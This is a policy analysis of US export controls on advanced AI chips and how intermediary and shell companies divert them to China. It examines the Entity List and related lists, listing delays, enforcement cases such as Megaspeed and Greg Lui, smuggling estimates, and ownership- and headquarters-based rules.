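# Restricted-party lists and the diversion of AI chips through intermediary companies

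## How AI chips are controlled and how intermediary companies divert them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, that exceed performance limits set in US export rules. Nvidia's H100 and B200 are the best-known examples of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules as part of the Export Administration Regulations. The rules mainly target China because US officials fear that Chinese companies and the Chinese military will use the chips to build AI systems that threaten American security.

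Despite export controls, AI chips reach China, mostly through intermediaries. An intermediary is a company that buys or handles chips on their way to someone else, knowingly or not. Diversion occurs when the chips go to a buyer or country for which they had no licence. Some intermediaries are shell companies, which are registered but do little or no business of their own. Others are front companies, whose apparent business hides the real buyer. BIS can cut an intermediary off from US technology by putting it on a public list, but officials have to find the company first, and its owners can quickly form another. To address this, some people want BIS to list companies sooner, some want rules that do not depend on lists, and some want sellers to do more of the checking. Others warn that quick listings will harm innocent firms.

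### Controls on the chip

One kind of control is based on the item, so whether a seller needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is and where it is going.

The October 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on computing power and a limit on the speed at which chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded by designing the H800 to fall just under the limits, as Hindustan Times' *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* recounts. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the test so that computing power alone was enough. The main measure since then has been "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works on. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores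 about 16,000, compared with the main threshold of 4,800. Some chips below that threshold still need a licence if their performance is high for their area of silicon.

The US has tightened and then loosened its rules on chip exports to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and dropped the restriction in July. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register include a cap on a product's sales to China at half its US sales. Buyers covered by separate end-user restrictions remain off limits.

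For diversion, a chip's destination matters more than its performance. Until November 2026, US rules restricted advanced chips going to China and Macau, and to companies with headquarters there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A seller could ship H100s to a Malaysian company in Malaysia without a licence. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), changed that when it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers unusually prone to diversion, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule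 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s.

### Controls on the buyer

The other kind of control attaches to a named party, and BIS keeps four lists for the purpose.

The Entity List is the most important restricted-party list for chips. It names foreign parties to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses, and it lists more than 3,000 companies, according to The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*. On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that sellers now need a licence to send these companies anything that falls under the Export Administration Regulations, however ordinary,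 and that BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not state that any diversion had taken place.

The Unverified List is milder. BIS uses it for foreign parties whose good faith its officials could not confirm, typically because an end-use check (a visit to confirm that exported goods are in the right place and with the right party) failed or never happened. Companies can still sell to a listed party, but they cannot use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying, and must collect a signed statement from the buyer about how it will use the goods.

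The Military End-User List names companies, mostly in China, that BIS has identified as serving armed forces. Sellers need a licence to send them a specified range of items that other buyers in the same country could receive without one. The list is explicitly not exhaustive, and a seller who knows that an unlisted buyer is a military end user must also apply for a licence. The list adds little for the most powerful chips, which already need a licence for China.

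The Denied Persons List is the harshest of the lists. BIS issues an order removing a person's or company's export privileges, often after a conviction or a proven violation, and nobody may take part in an export transaction with that party. Normally no licence is available for such a transaction. Unlike the Entity List, the Denied Persons List can include people and companies inside the United States.

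The Megaspeed listing set off an argument about how item and party controls overlap. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, pointed out that BIS had left "Footnote 4" off the entries, a marking that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Most Nvidia chips are made in Taiwan, so McGuire concluded that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees because a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under US jurisdiction wherever they are made. That looks right for the top chips, since BIS kept the separate rule in force in November. By then, Megaspeed's suppliers needed a licence for Singapore even without the listing, so the listing changes the likely decision on their application.

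A listing applies to the legal entity that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names. When BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023, Inspur's Silicon Valley office renamed itself Aivres. The Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would extend a listing to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

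### How the committee adds and removes names

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List and the Military End-User List. Commerce chairs the committee, and the other members come from the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. BIS handles the other two lists itself.

Any member agency can propose a name. The chair circulates the proposal, and the members vote within 30 days unless they all agree to wait. Adding a company or tightening its entry takes a majority vote, while removing a company or loosening its entry takes a unanimous one. An agency that loses the vote can take the matter to a more senior interagency committee, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. A listed company can ask in writing to be removed. The committee votes on the request, and the company cannot appeal a refusal within the agency.

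The 30 days start when the proposal circulates. No similar deadline applies to gathering evidence and drafting the case before that, or to publishing the rule after the vote. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS change the list by a final rule, without first asking for public comment. The Megaspeed rule took effect when BIS put it on public inspection, two days before formal publication. Goods already on their way could still arrive if the parties completed the transaction within 30 days, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*.

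### Where sellers lose sight of the buyer

An AI chip changes hands several times. Nvidia designs it and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. A server builder such as Supermicro or Dell mounts it in a machine, usually with seven others. The builder may sell that machine directly to a large cloud company, or to a distributor that supplies the resellers who sell to end customers. Freight forwarders carry the goods and often handle the customs paperwork.

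Each seller deals with the next company in the chain and relies on documents for information about the rest. A manufacturer can follow its immediate customers and perhaps their customers. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* argues that tracing goods to the final user would cost too much and might drive away legitimate clients. The first gap in oversight is therefore usually at the reseller, the only company in the chain that deals with the supposed end customer. Another gap comes after delivery, because a server delivered to the right building can be moved a month later.

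Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to accept in-person inspections. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*, these checks are often done by local sales staff at Nvidia and Supermicro, who have an incentive to make the sale.

A seller's own people may know where the goods are going. In 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors say the defendants worked with brokers who had Chinese customers and sent the servers through a company that could not have stored or used so many machines. No court has ruled on the charges. If they are proven, better paperwork would not have helped much, because the people responsible for it took part in the scheme.

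### The charges against Greg Lui

Greg Lui owns Earthmade Computer, a server reseller in City of Industry, California. A grand jury indicted him on 29 September 2026, and federal agents arrested him on 1 October. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

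The indictment includes an order Lui placed in January 2024 for 27 servers costing $7.614 million in total, or about $282,000 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*. The servers contained H100s, normally eight to a server, so the order probably came to 216 chips. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* reports that a packing list showed the servers travelling from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone on to China.

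If the prosecutors' account is right, nobody outside the scheme saw enough to stop it. The manufacturer had an order from a Californian company and documents naming a permitted customer, and US customs saw a shipment to Malaysia, which did not need a licence at the time. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Freight companies do not usually pay for data-centre hardware, but a manufacturer would not have seen Earthmade's bank account.

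The Entity List could not have stopped Earthmade, because the list covers foreign parties. BIS could have listed the Malaysian shippers or the Chinese buyer if it had known about them, and it could have moved to deny Earthmade's export privileges. Under the November 2026 rule, the same order would need a licence, so BIS would at least see the Malaysian customer's name before the servers left. The indictment came 32 months after the order.

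### How much computing power gets through

The best recent estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent remotely.

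Epoch AI estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. The first starts from the export side, with a table of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 that totals about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts assumed that the allegations are about 80 percent accurate and that about 25 percent of diversion comes to light. This gives 282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 900,000. The model's median is lower, at about 530,000, presumably because it also discounts individual cases. For instance, it allows for the possibility that none of the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres went to China.

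The second method starts from the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. It multiplies an estimated number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by an estimated volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year), then adds an allowance for chips that never pass through a vendor. This gives about 700,000. The published figure blends the two methods and gives more weight to the first.

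The estimate's order of magnitude seems sound, but its median seems much less reliable. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversions in the table, and neither case has been through a court. The detection rate is close to a guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI gives its range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text but 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are roughly similar, but they provide less support than they appear to because ChinaTalk built on the Center's figure and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from the Center.

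The Lui case is consistent with most of the trade going undetected. Epoch AI published its table in April 2026, before the indictment, so Earthmade is missing from it. At the price of the January 2024 order, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, or about 8,500 H100s, though some of the chips were older A100s. That would make Earthmade one of the larger cases on record, and its alleged shipments ended before 2025.

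### Five dates in the life of an intermediary

Arguments about whether listing is too slow often confuse several different delays, which can be separated using five dates. Megaspeed is the best-documented intermediary on the list, but two of its five dates are missing from the public record.

| Date | What it marks | Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | The company comes into legal existence | 2023 |
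| First purchase | It first buys advanced AI chips | No exact public date |
| Detection | US officials first treat it as a possible diverter | 2024 |
| Committee approval | The End-User Review Committee votes to list it | Not public |
| Publication | BIS releases the rule and sellers must obey it | 23 November 2026 |

The listing delay is the time from a company's formation to the publication of its listing, which for Megaspeed was between three and four years. The time from first purchase to publication matters more for diversion, because the company can buy chips during that period without appearing on any list. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes.

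The date a company was formed is usually the easiest to find, since company registers record it, and it can be informative. Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025) reports prosecutors' claim that the owners of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, founded it shortly after BIS began requiring licences for the chips they are accused of exporting. The date of detection is harder to find, because it often becomes public only through an indictment or an official statement, and companies may act on suspicions of their own. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, cited in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, Nvidia's sales records were requested in May 2025, and Nvidia itself decided to stop selling to the company in June 2025. The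 listing came 17 months later. BIS did not announce when the committee voted, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time went to investigation and how much to paperwork.

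## The case for listing intermediaries sooner

BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Advocates of faster listing think officials could have closed most of that gap with their existing powers. They argue that diversion networks keep forming and renaming companies, so BIS has to keep adding names just to cover the same share of those companies. Delay also does harm because a listing affects only future sales, so the chips an intermediary bought earlier stay wherever it sent them.

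### Why the list has to keep growing

Koren and Spicher (2026), analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argued in mid-2026 that procurement networks continually shift to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies that matter. Their example in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* is Tenco Technology Company, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. Tenco changed its name in 2022 and again in 2024, and BIS amended the entry each time. A renamed company is still the same legal party, but a seller whose software searches for names could easily miss it.

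Suppose, for illustration, that each month 5 percent of the companies buying for barred users drop out and new ones take their place. After 13 months, a list that nobody updates would have about half its original coverage (0.95 to the power of 13 is 0.51). The true rate might be higher, since a listed company has more reason than others to close. But if networks can replace a company within weeks, BIS would fall behind even with monthly additions.

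BIS has often listed companies for acting on behalf of parties already on the list. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes additions that included front companies and buying agents for the Advanced Engineering Research Organization, a Pakistani company that BIS had listed in 2014. In March 2025, BIS added six subsidiaries of Inspur, two years after it listed the parent. Some of them had helped the parent get around its own listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reported that in September 2025 BIS listed two Chinese firms for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC, China's top chipmaker.

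A listing also warns every seller at once, which matters most for obscure companies. Most people in the chip industry know to be careful with DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, but they are much less likely to recognise a year-old reseller in Penang.

Listings may also make enforcement easier, because showing that a seller shipped to a name on a public list is much simpler than showing what the seller knew about an unlisted front company. By late June 2026, six of the year's seven export enforcement actions had come from Entity List violations, according to Koren and Spicher. Seven is a small number, and counting the cases officials chose to bring doesn't measure how much diversion they prevented.

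In its 2026 report, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party uses criminal cases to argue that enforcement is "largely reactive", often beginning only after the hardware has changed hands. In one example, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over an attempt to order 750 servers, worth $170 million, through front companies in Thailand. In another, Singapore charged three people after a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life allegedly posed as the end user of Dell and Supermicro servers. BIS could have listed either set of companies if it had known about them in time. Other cases in the report allegedly ran through American firms, such as a property company in Tampa, and BIS cannot put those on the Entity List.

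The Committee's best example of why waiting is risky is a Shanghai plant where, according to Reuters, the Chinese chipmaker Huali was preparing an advanced production line. The plant was not on the Entity List, and the Committee warns that it may already have all the tools it needs by the time the United States and its allies agree to restrict it. The same reasoning applies to an intermediary that can place a few very large orders in its first year.

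However, the Committee's recommendations only partly support listing intermediaries sooner. The Committee wants Congress to direct BIS to evaluate three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, for the list, but as far as the report shows, these companies use chips and do not pass them on. To address intermediaries, the Committee mainly recommends a bill that would require security mechanisms in exported chips and another that would write the Affiliates Rule into law.

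### Thirteen months without an addition

From 2018 to 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added to the Entity List every 35 days on average, by Koren and Spicher's count. The pace slowed in 2025, when BIS added nobody between March and September. It listed 32 parties in September, then 26 companies and three addresses on 8 October in its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). It made no more additions until 23 November 2026, 411 days later. By 26 June 2026 the gap had passed eight months and was already the longest since 2008. At its 2018–2024 pace, BIS would have published 11 rounds of additions during the gap.

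The pause followed a trade truce with China. Reuters reported in June 2026, in a story that Malay Mail ran as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*, that the United States had held off listing more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek and CXMT, China's top maker of memory chips. Two people familiar with the matter said the interagency committee had approved names in 2025 that Commerce had not published. Philip Luck of CSIS compared the list to whack-a-mole, in which "you've got to keep whacking the moles".

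The backlog is the advocates' best evidence. The agencies had already voted to list these companies, so only publication remained. The usual defence of a slow listing, that officials need time to gather facts and persuade other agencies, therefore does not apply. Listing the companies sooner would not have required more investigators or a lower standard of proof.

The backlog is weaker evidence about chip intermediaries, though. One of Reuters' sources said at least 75 of the approved companies were in advanced chip production, chipmaking equipment and AI modelling. Another said that several companies awaiting listing had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. The companies most relevant to diversion were a separate group of dozens of Chinese firms that officials had identified in 2025 as selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. Reuters did not say whether the committee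 had voted on them. Listing these firms might alert sellers abroad and cut the firms off from ordinary American goods, but they operate in China, where advanced chips already need a licence whoever the buyer is.

The November additions ended the pause but did little to reduce the backlog. According to the Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Commerce official said that all seven companies had links to Megaspeed. By then the Megaspeed case had become a political scandal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained on television that the company was still not on the list. Bot Mutiny gives all seven names, and DeepSeek and CXMT are not among them.

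The June figure is still the latest public count of the waiting companies. Even if all seven companies added in November came from that group, more than 90 would remain, unless officials have withdrawn some. One round of seven connected companies is small compared with the 80 that BIS added in March 2025, so it is too early to say that regular additions have resumed.

### Letters to individual sellers

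When Reuters asked about the delay, BIS replied that it uses "many policy and enforcement tools". Some of those tools are faster than the Entity List, and people who want quicker action can cite them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write to a named exporter to say that it needs a licence for a particular sale, or for any sale of certain goods to a particular company. Exporters call these "is informed" letters. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) gives the grounds for sending one. The ground that best fits intermediaries is an "unacceptable risk" that the buyer is acting as an agent, front or shell company for a party on the Entity List. A senior BIS official can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. BIS does not have to publish a rule, and the End-User Review Committee can add the buyer to the Entity List afterwards.

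A letter can also stop goods already in transit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control Policy*, as it stood in July 2026, requires an exporter who receives a notice to halt such shipments until it gets a licence. The Megaspeed listing let goods in transit through for 30 days.

BIS has used such a notice for AI chips. In August 2022, about six weeks before the October rule, Nvidia told investors that the government had required licences for sales of its A100 and H100 to China, effective immediately. The notice covered two products and whole countries, so it is weak evidence of how well letters work against a single buyer. BIS does not publish letters about single buyers, and outsiders cannot tell how often it sends them.

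The main weakness of a letter is that it binds only the seller who receives it. BIS could cover most first sales of AI servers by writing to Nvidia and a handful of server builders, but an intermediary can turn to one of the many resellers further down the supply chain, and officials would have to guess which one. A letter could also do harm by alerting a dishonest reseller. If the charges against Greg Lui are true, a letter to Earthmade about its Malaysian customers would have told the people running the scheme that BIS was watching.

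The pause in listings also weakened this tool, because BIS can use the ground for fronts and shell companies only if the party behind them is on the Entity List. DeepSeek is not on the list, though a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that it had tried to use Southeast Asian shell companies to get American chips. To stop a sale to one of those companies, BIS would have to use a different ground, which has the same test as a listing. It would need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is, or is likely to become, involved in activities against US interests. Leaving a buyer off the list therefore makes it harder to act against the unknown companies that buy for it.

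### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order is harsher than a letter. Part 766 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement suspend a party's export privileges for up to 180 days without hearing from that party first, and BIS can renew the order. BIS must show that it needs the order to prevent an "imminent" violation, which can mean one that is about to happen or one that the circumstances make likely. While the order lasts, it has the same effect as being on the Denied Persons List.

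Two features make these orders useful against intermediaries. BIS can extend an order to related companies, including those with the same owners or managers, which gives it some way to respond when a network opens another company. It can also act against American firms. In June 2022 it suspended the export privileges of three North Carolina companies that it accused of sending China technical drawings for satellite and rocket prototypes.

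BIS rarely knows much about a new company. A shell company formed last month has no record of violations, and officials may know only that it has an odd address and is trying to make a very large purchase. That could support a letter or perhaps a listing, since both can be based on risk, but it would probably be too little for a denial order. A denial order also lapses unless BIS renews it every six months.

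### When officials cannot check the buyer

The third tool applies when a foreign government obstructs an end-use check, and it requires no evidence of wrongdoing. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, said China's commerce ministry sometimes gave American officials only half a day to complete a check, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022).

On 7 October 2022, Matthew Axelrod, BIS's head of export enforcement, issued a memo setting deadlines for end-use checks, according to Torres Trade Law. If a check has not happened within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the foreign government's lack of cooperation then prevents a check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains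 that for companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on the day of the memo. A rule issued alongside the memo made a government's sustained refusal to cooperate a ground for listing, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

The second period ended on 6 December, and ten days later BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List (*Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List*, Federal Register, 2022). The same rule removed 26 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List because BIS had verified them. Eleven of those had been added only in October. The deadline probably helped to persuade Chinese officials to allow checks, although the rule contains no explanation for the change. If so, advocates can argue that a fast process also clears innocent companies sooner.

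Under the policy, at least 120 days pass before the Entity List process starts for a new buyer. Being put on the Unverified List in the meantime has little effect on an intermediary. Before November 2026, a Malaysian company on that list could have signed the required statement and kept buying H100s.

The policy also fits China and Russia better than the places where many chip intermediaries operate. Singapore's police worked with Commerce agents on the check of Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny, so the Entity List deadline would not have applied. When the government cooperates but the company does not, BIS can list the company for its own conduct, such as refusing access or giving false information. For example, Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS put Small Leopard Electronics on the Unverified List in 2023 and moved it to the Entity List in October 2024 after the company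 evaded a check.

BIS has not always followed up on failed checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks related to Russia and Belarus. In the 2023 fiscal year, which covers the first year of the new policy, BIS could not verify the buyer in 65 checks, and only eight of those led to a listing on the Unverified List. In one case, a company had not answered officials and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer who tried to check it recommended a listing, but nobody put the name forward, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

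BIS's internal guidelines leave that step to the staff's judgement, and the 2022 deadlines cover government obstruction, which not all of the 65 cases involved. Even so, the audit suggests a new deadline would achieve little unless BIS also had the staff to act on it. The auditors found that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exported items each year, so most intermediaries would never face a check.

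It is unclear whether BIS still applies the two 60-day deadlines. They come from a memo, which a later head of enforcement could drop without publishing a rule. Even if the deadlines stayed in force during the 13-month pause, they could not have led to any new listings, because BIS was not publishing additions to the Entity List.

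## The case for rules that work without listing each company

Listings, letters and denial orders all require officials to notice a particular company first. Some people think this is too slow, because a network can register a company in days, while BIS took more than three years to list Megaspeed. They want restrictions to depend on facts that apply from a company's first day, such as its owner, its parent's home country or the place where it takes delivery.

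In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) argues for country-wide controls on chipmaking machines. McGuire says measures aimed at single companies "cannot keep pace" with China's building of new plants and its complex corporate structures, while country-wide controls leave far fewer openings for diversion inside China. McGuire's examples include unlisted Huawei plants across the street from listed ones, and GTX Semiconductor, described as a "cut out" that exists to get around the listing of its parent. McGuire would still keep the lists, and asks BIS to add every affiliate of the main Chinese chipmakers.

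The argument applies only partly to AI chips. Chipmaking machines are hard to hide because they are huge and many need regular servicing by the manufacturer, but a server with eight H100s can be shipped as ordinary air freight. The United States has also required licences for advanced AI chips going to China since 2022, and smugglers responded by sending them through other countries. An equivalent of McGuire's proposal for AI chips would therefore have to cover the intermediary companies and countries. How well such a rule works depends on how easily a smuggling network can change the trait that the rule relies on.

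### Subsidiaries of listed companies

For most of the Entity List's history, a listing covered a company's branch offices, which are part of the company, but not a subsidiary, parent or sister company that was "legally distinct" from it. A listed company could therefore set up a wholly owned subsidiary, and sellers could supply it unless they knew it was buying for its parent. According to BIS guidance quoted by Kharon, using "an agent, a front, or a shell company" to buy for a listed party would probably break the rules. But that test depends on what the subsidiary does with the goods, which a seller usually cannot see.

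Under the old standard, BIS took two years after listing Inspur to add six of its subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued on 29 September 2025, would have extended the parent's listing to any foreign subsidiary in which Inspur held at least half the shares. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, one aim of the rule was to spare BIS from finding and adding affiliates one at a time.

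The rule covers any foreign company in which listed parties hold 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Listed parties are those on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, or under certain Treasury Department sanctions. The seller is strictly liable, so a shipment to a half-owned subsidiary breaks the rule even if the seller did not know who owned it.

Holdings by different listed parties count together, and if they reach half, the strictest terms that apply to any of those owners apply to the whole company. Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a company owned 45 percent by a military end user and 10 percent by an Entity List company. Together the stakes exceed half, and the 10 percent stake brings the company under the broad Entity List restrictions.

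Kharon describes a longer ownership chain. Companies A and B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent, for a total of exactly 50 percent, so the rule restricts C. If C owns 50 percent of Company D, the rule restricts D too, even though A and B together indirectly own only 25 percent of it (0.5 × 0.5). This is because the rule applies the same test at each level and treats C like a listed owner.

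Starting afresh can also leave companies unrestricted. If A owned 49 percent of C and no other listed party held a stake, the rule would not restrict C. It would not restrict D either, even if C owned all of D. A's share of D would then be 49 percent, almost twice the share that was enough to restrict a company in Kharon's example.

Sales to a company that is 49 percent owned by a listed party still face some scrutiny. An exporter who knows that a buyer has a listed shareholder must find out the percentage, and if it cannot, it must get a licence or find an exception that applies. BIS also treats a large minority stake or a shared board member as a red flag, so the seller must look further before shipping. When the listed shareholder has only a minority stake, the restriction is therefore not automatic and depends on the seller's diligence and honesty.

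The most widely quoted estimate is that the Affiliates Rule would restrict about 20,000 more companies in China. If BIS added 80 companies, the size of its March 2025 round, every 35 days, its average interval from 2018 to 2024, it would take about 24 years to name 20,000. That is a strong argument for an ownership rule in general, but the estimate has little bearing on AI chips, because companies in China already need a licence for those whether or not they have a listed owner.

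The subsidiaries that matter for chip diversion are outside China, and a separate rule based on headquarters covers most of those with Chinese parents. The Affiliates Rule would mainly add subsidiaries of listed companies that are based outside China. For example, it would restrict a new company that Megaspeed set up in a country with no licence requirement for chips. It would also subject listed companies' affiliates to the Entity List's harsher review. It would not apply to Aivres, Inspur's renamed Silicon Valley office, because it covers only foreign companies.

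### A rule that depends on trade talks

The White House agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it began, in a trade truce that also eased China's controls on rare earths. Exporters never had to comply with the rule in full, because a temporary licence, due to run until 1 December, allowed some sales to affiliates in allied countries and to certain joint ventures.

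The suspension was supposed to last a year, but four days before it was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved its end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China.

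The Affiliates Rule went on hold during the same truce in which BIS stopped adding to the Entity List, which weakens the argument that general rules avoid the delays and politics of naming companies. A general rule may be even easier to bargain away, since a single decision suspends it for thousands of companies.

### When the owners change

Even a working ownership rule would have trouble with owners who give up their shares. Kharon looked through company records for two listed businesspeople and their associates.

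One was Graham Avery, a British aviation entrepreneur. BIS listed him and PremiAir Aerospace in September 2020, accusing them of involvement in a scheme to buy helicopters for an Iranian military user. Avery has denied knowing of any such scheme. According to Kharon, he had transferred one company to a business associate that February, and later transferred four more to a woman whom social media posts identify as his daughter, or to a company she owned. On 1 October 2025, two days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule, he transferred another company to her and a close associate in equal shares.

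If the transfers are genuine, the Affiliates Rule does not cover those companies, because neither new owner is listed. Owners hand companies to their children for ordinary reasons, and Kharon does not show that any of these firms bought restricted goods. Still, the records show that a listed person can stop being the owner within days while remaining close to the new owners.

The other case is closer to the problem of replacement companies. In July 2021 BIS listed Beijing E-Science, a laboratory equipment company, along with its manager, Wingel Zhang, and a related Hong Kong firm, for supplying restricted technology to sanctioned parties. It did not list Minxian Kong, who held a majority interest in Beijing E-Science through another company. Seven days after the listing, Kong founded Microblox Technology, which works in a similar field from the same Beijing address. Zhang has a supervisory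 role at Microblox, and a German firm announced a distribution agreement with the company in 2024.

The Affiliates Rule would miss Microblox even if it were in force. It extends restrictions from a listed company down to its subsidiaries, but not up to an unlisted owner or across to that owner's other companies. Kong personally owns all of Microblox, and Zhang has a role there but owns no part of it. BIS could close this gap by listing the owner together with the company, which would extend the restrictions to the owner's other companies.

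Neither case involves AI chips, and Kharon picked both because they were suspicious, so they don't show how often this happens. Seven days is still a useful figure for how long a replacement can take. Ownership rules are even less effective when a successor's shareholders are new, as with Nettrix, a server maker founded by former executives of a listed company. They are also hard to apply when a nominee holds shares on paper for somebody else. Using a nominee does not change who is liable under the Affiliates Rule, since indirect ownership counts, but it makes the owner much harder for a seller to find.

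### Companies with Chinese parents

The headquarters rule applies whether or not a company is on a list. A seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere outside the United States if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The headquarters rule covers companies that the Affiliates Rule would miss. DeepSeek is not on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would not cover its subsidiaries. Under the headquarters rule, a Singapore subsidiary of DeepSeek needs a licence from the day it opens, even for a single H100. BIS does not have to know that the subsidiary exists, but the seller has to find out who the parent is.

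For about a year, exporters had reason to doubt that the rule still applied to the most powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) gives the history. The requirement began on 17 November 2023 as a control on particular kinds of buyer. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, moved the part covering the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new system, whose provisions by then included the 2023 requirement for those chips.

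In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS said the license requirement had never lapsed, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule and the promise not to enforce covered only what that rule had added. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback created.

It is unclear how much the ambiguity mattered. In the guidance, BIS says only that it had recently received questions. BIS also lets legitimate data centre operators keep using the chips they already have until further notice, which suggests it thought some chips had reached companies with Chinese parents without a licence. A dishonest exporter could now try to excuse such a sale as a misreading of the rules.

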